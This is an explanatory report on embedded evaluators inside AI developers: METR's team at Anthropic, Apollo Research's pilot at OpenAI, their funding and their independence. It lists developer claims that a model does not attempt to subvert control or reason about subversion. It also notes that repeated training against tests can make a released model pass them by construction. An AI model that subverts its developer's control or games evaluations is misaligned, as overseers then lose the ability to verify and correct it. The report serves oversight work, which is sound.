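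Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where six evaluators will work for four months and have the right to explain publicly what limited their work.

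Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
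- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning about subversion.

A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that there were none, so that claim leaves little room for convenient interpretation. The claim about strong evaluations leaves much more, because someone has to decide what counts as strong. Evaluators and developers could define "strong" in a registered plan.

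Embedded evaluators can also see how a developer uses test results during training, which a plan for analysing the finished model doesn't cover. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide further training. If a developer keeps training until a model passes enough tests, the released version will pass them almost by definition, even if the analysis follows a perfect plan. Embedded evaluators could count how many versions the developer tested and keep some tests hidden from the training team.

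Embedded evaluators are not fully independent. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee would satisfy the payment condition, but a firm that hopes to renew its contract still has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

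Embedded evaluators also have researcher degrees of freedom, since they choose tasks, set budgets and decide which runs count. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations and let them explain publicly where their conclusions differ. If each organisation registered its plan and recorded its conclusions before seeing the others', readers could tell how much the conclusions depended on who did the analysis.
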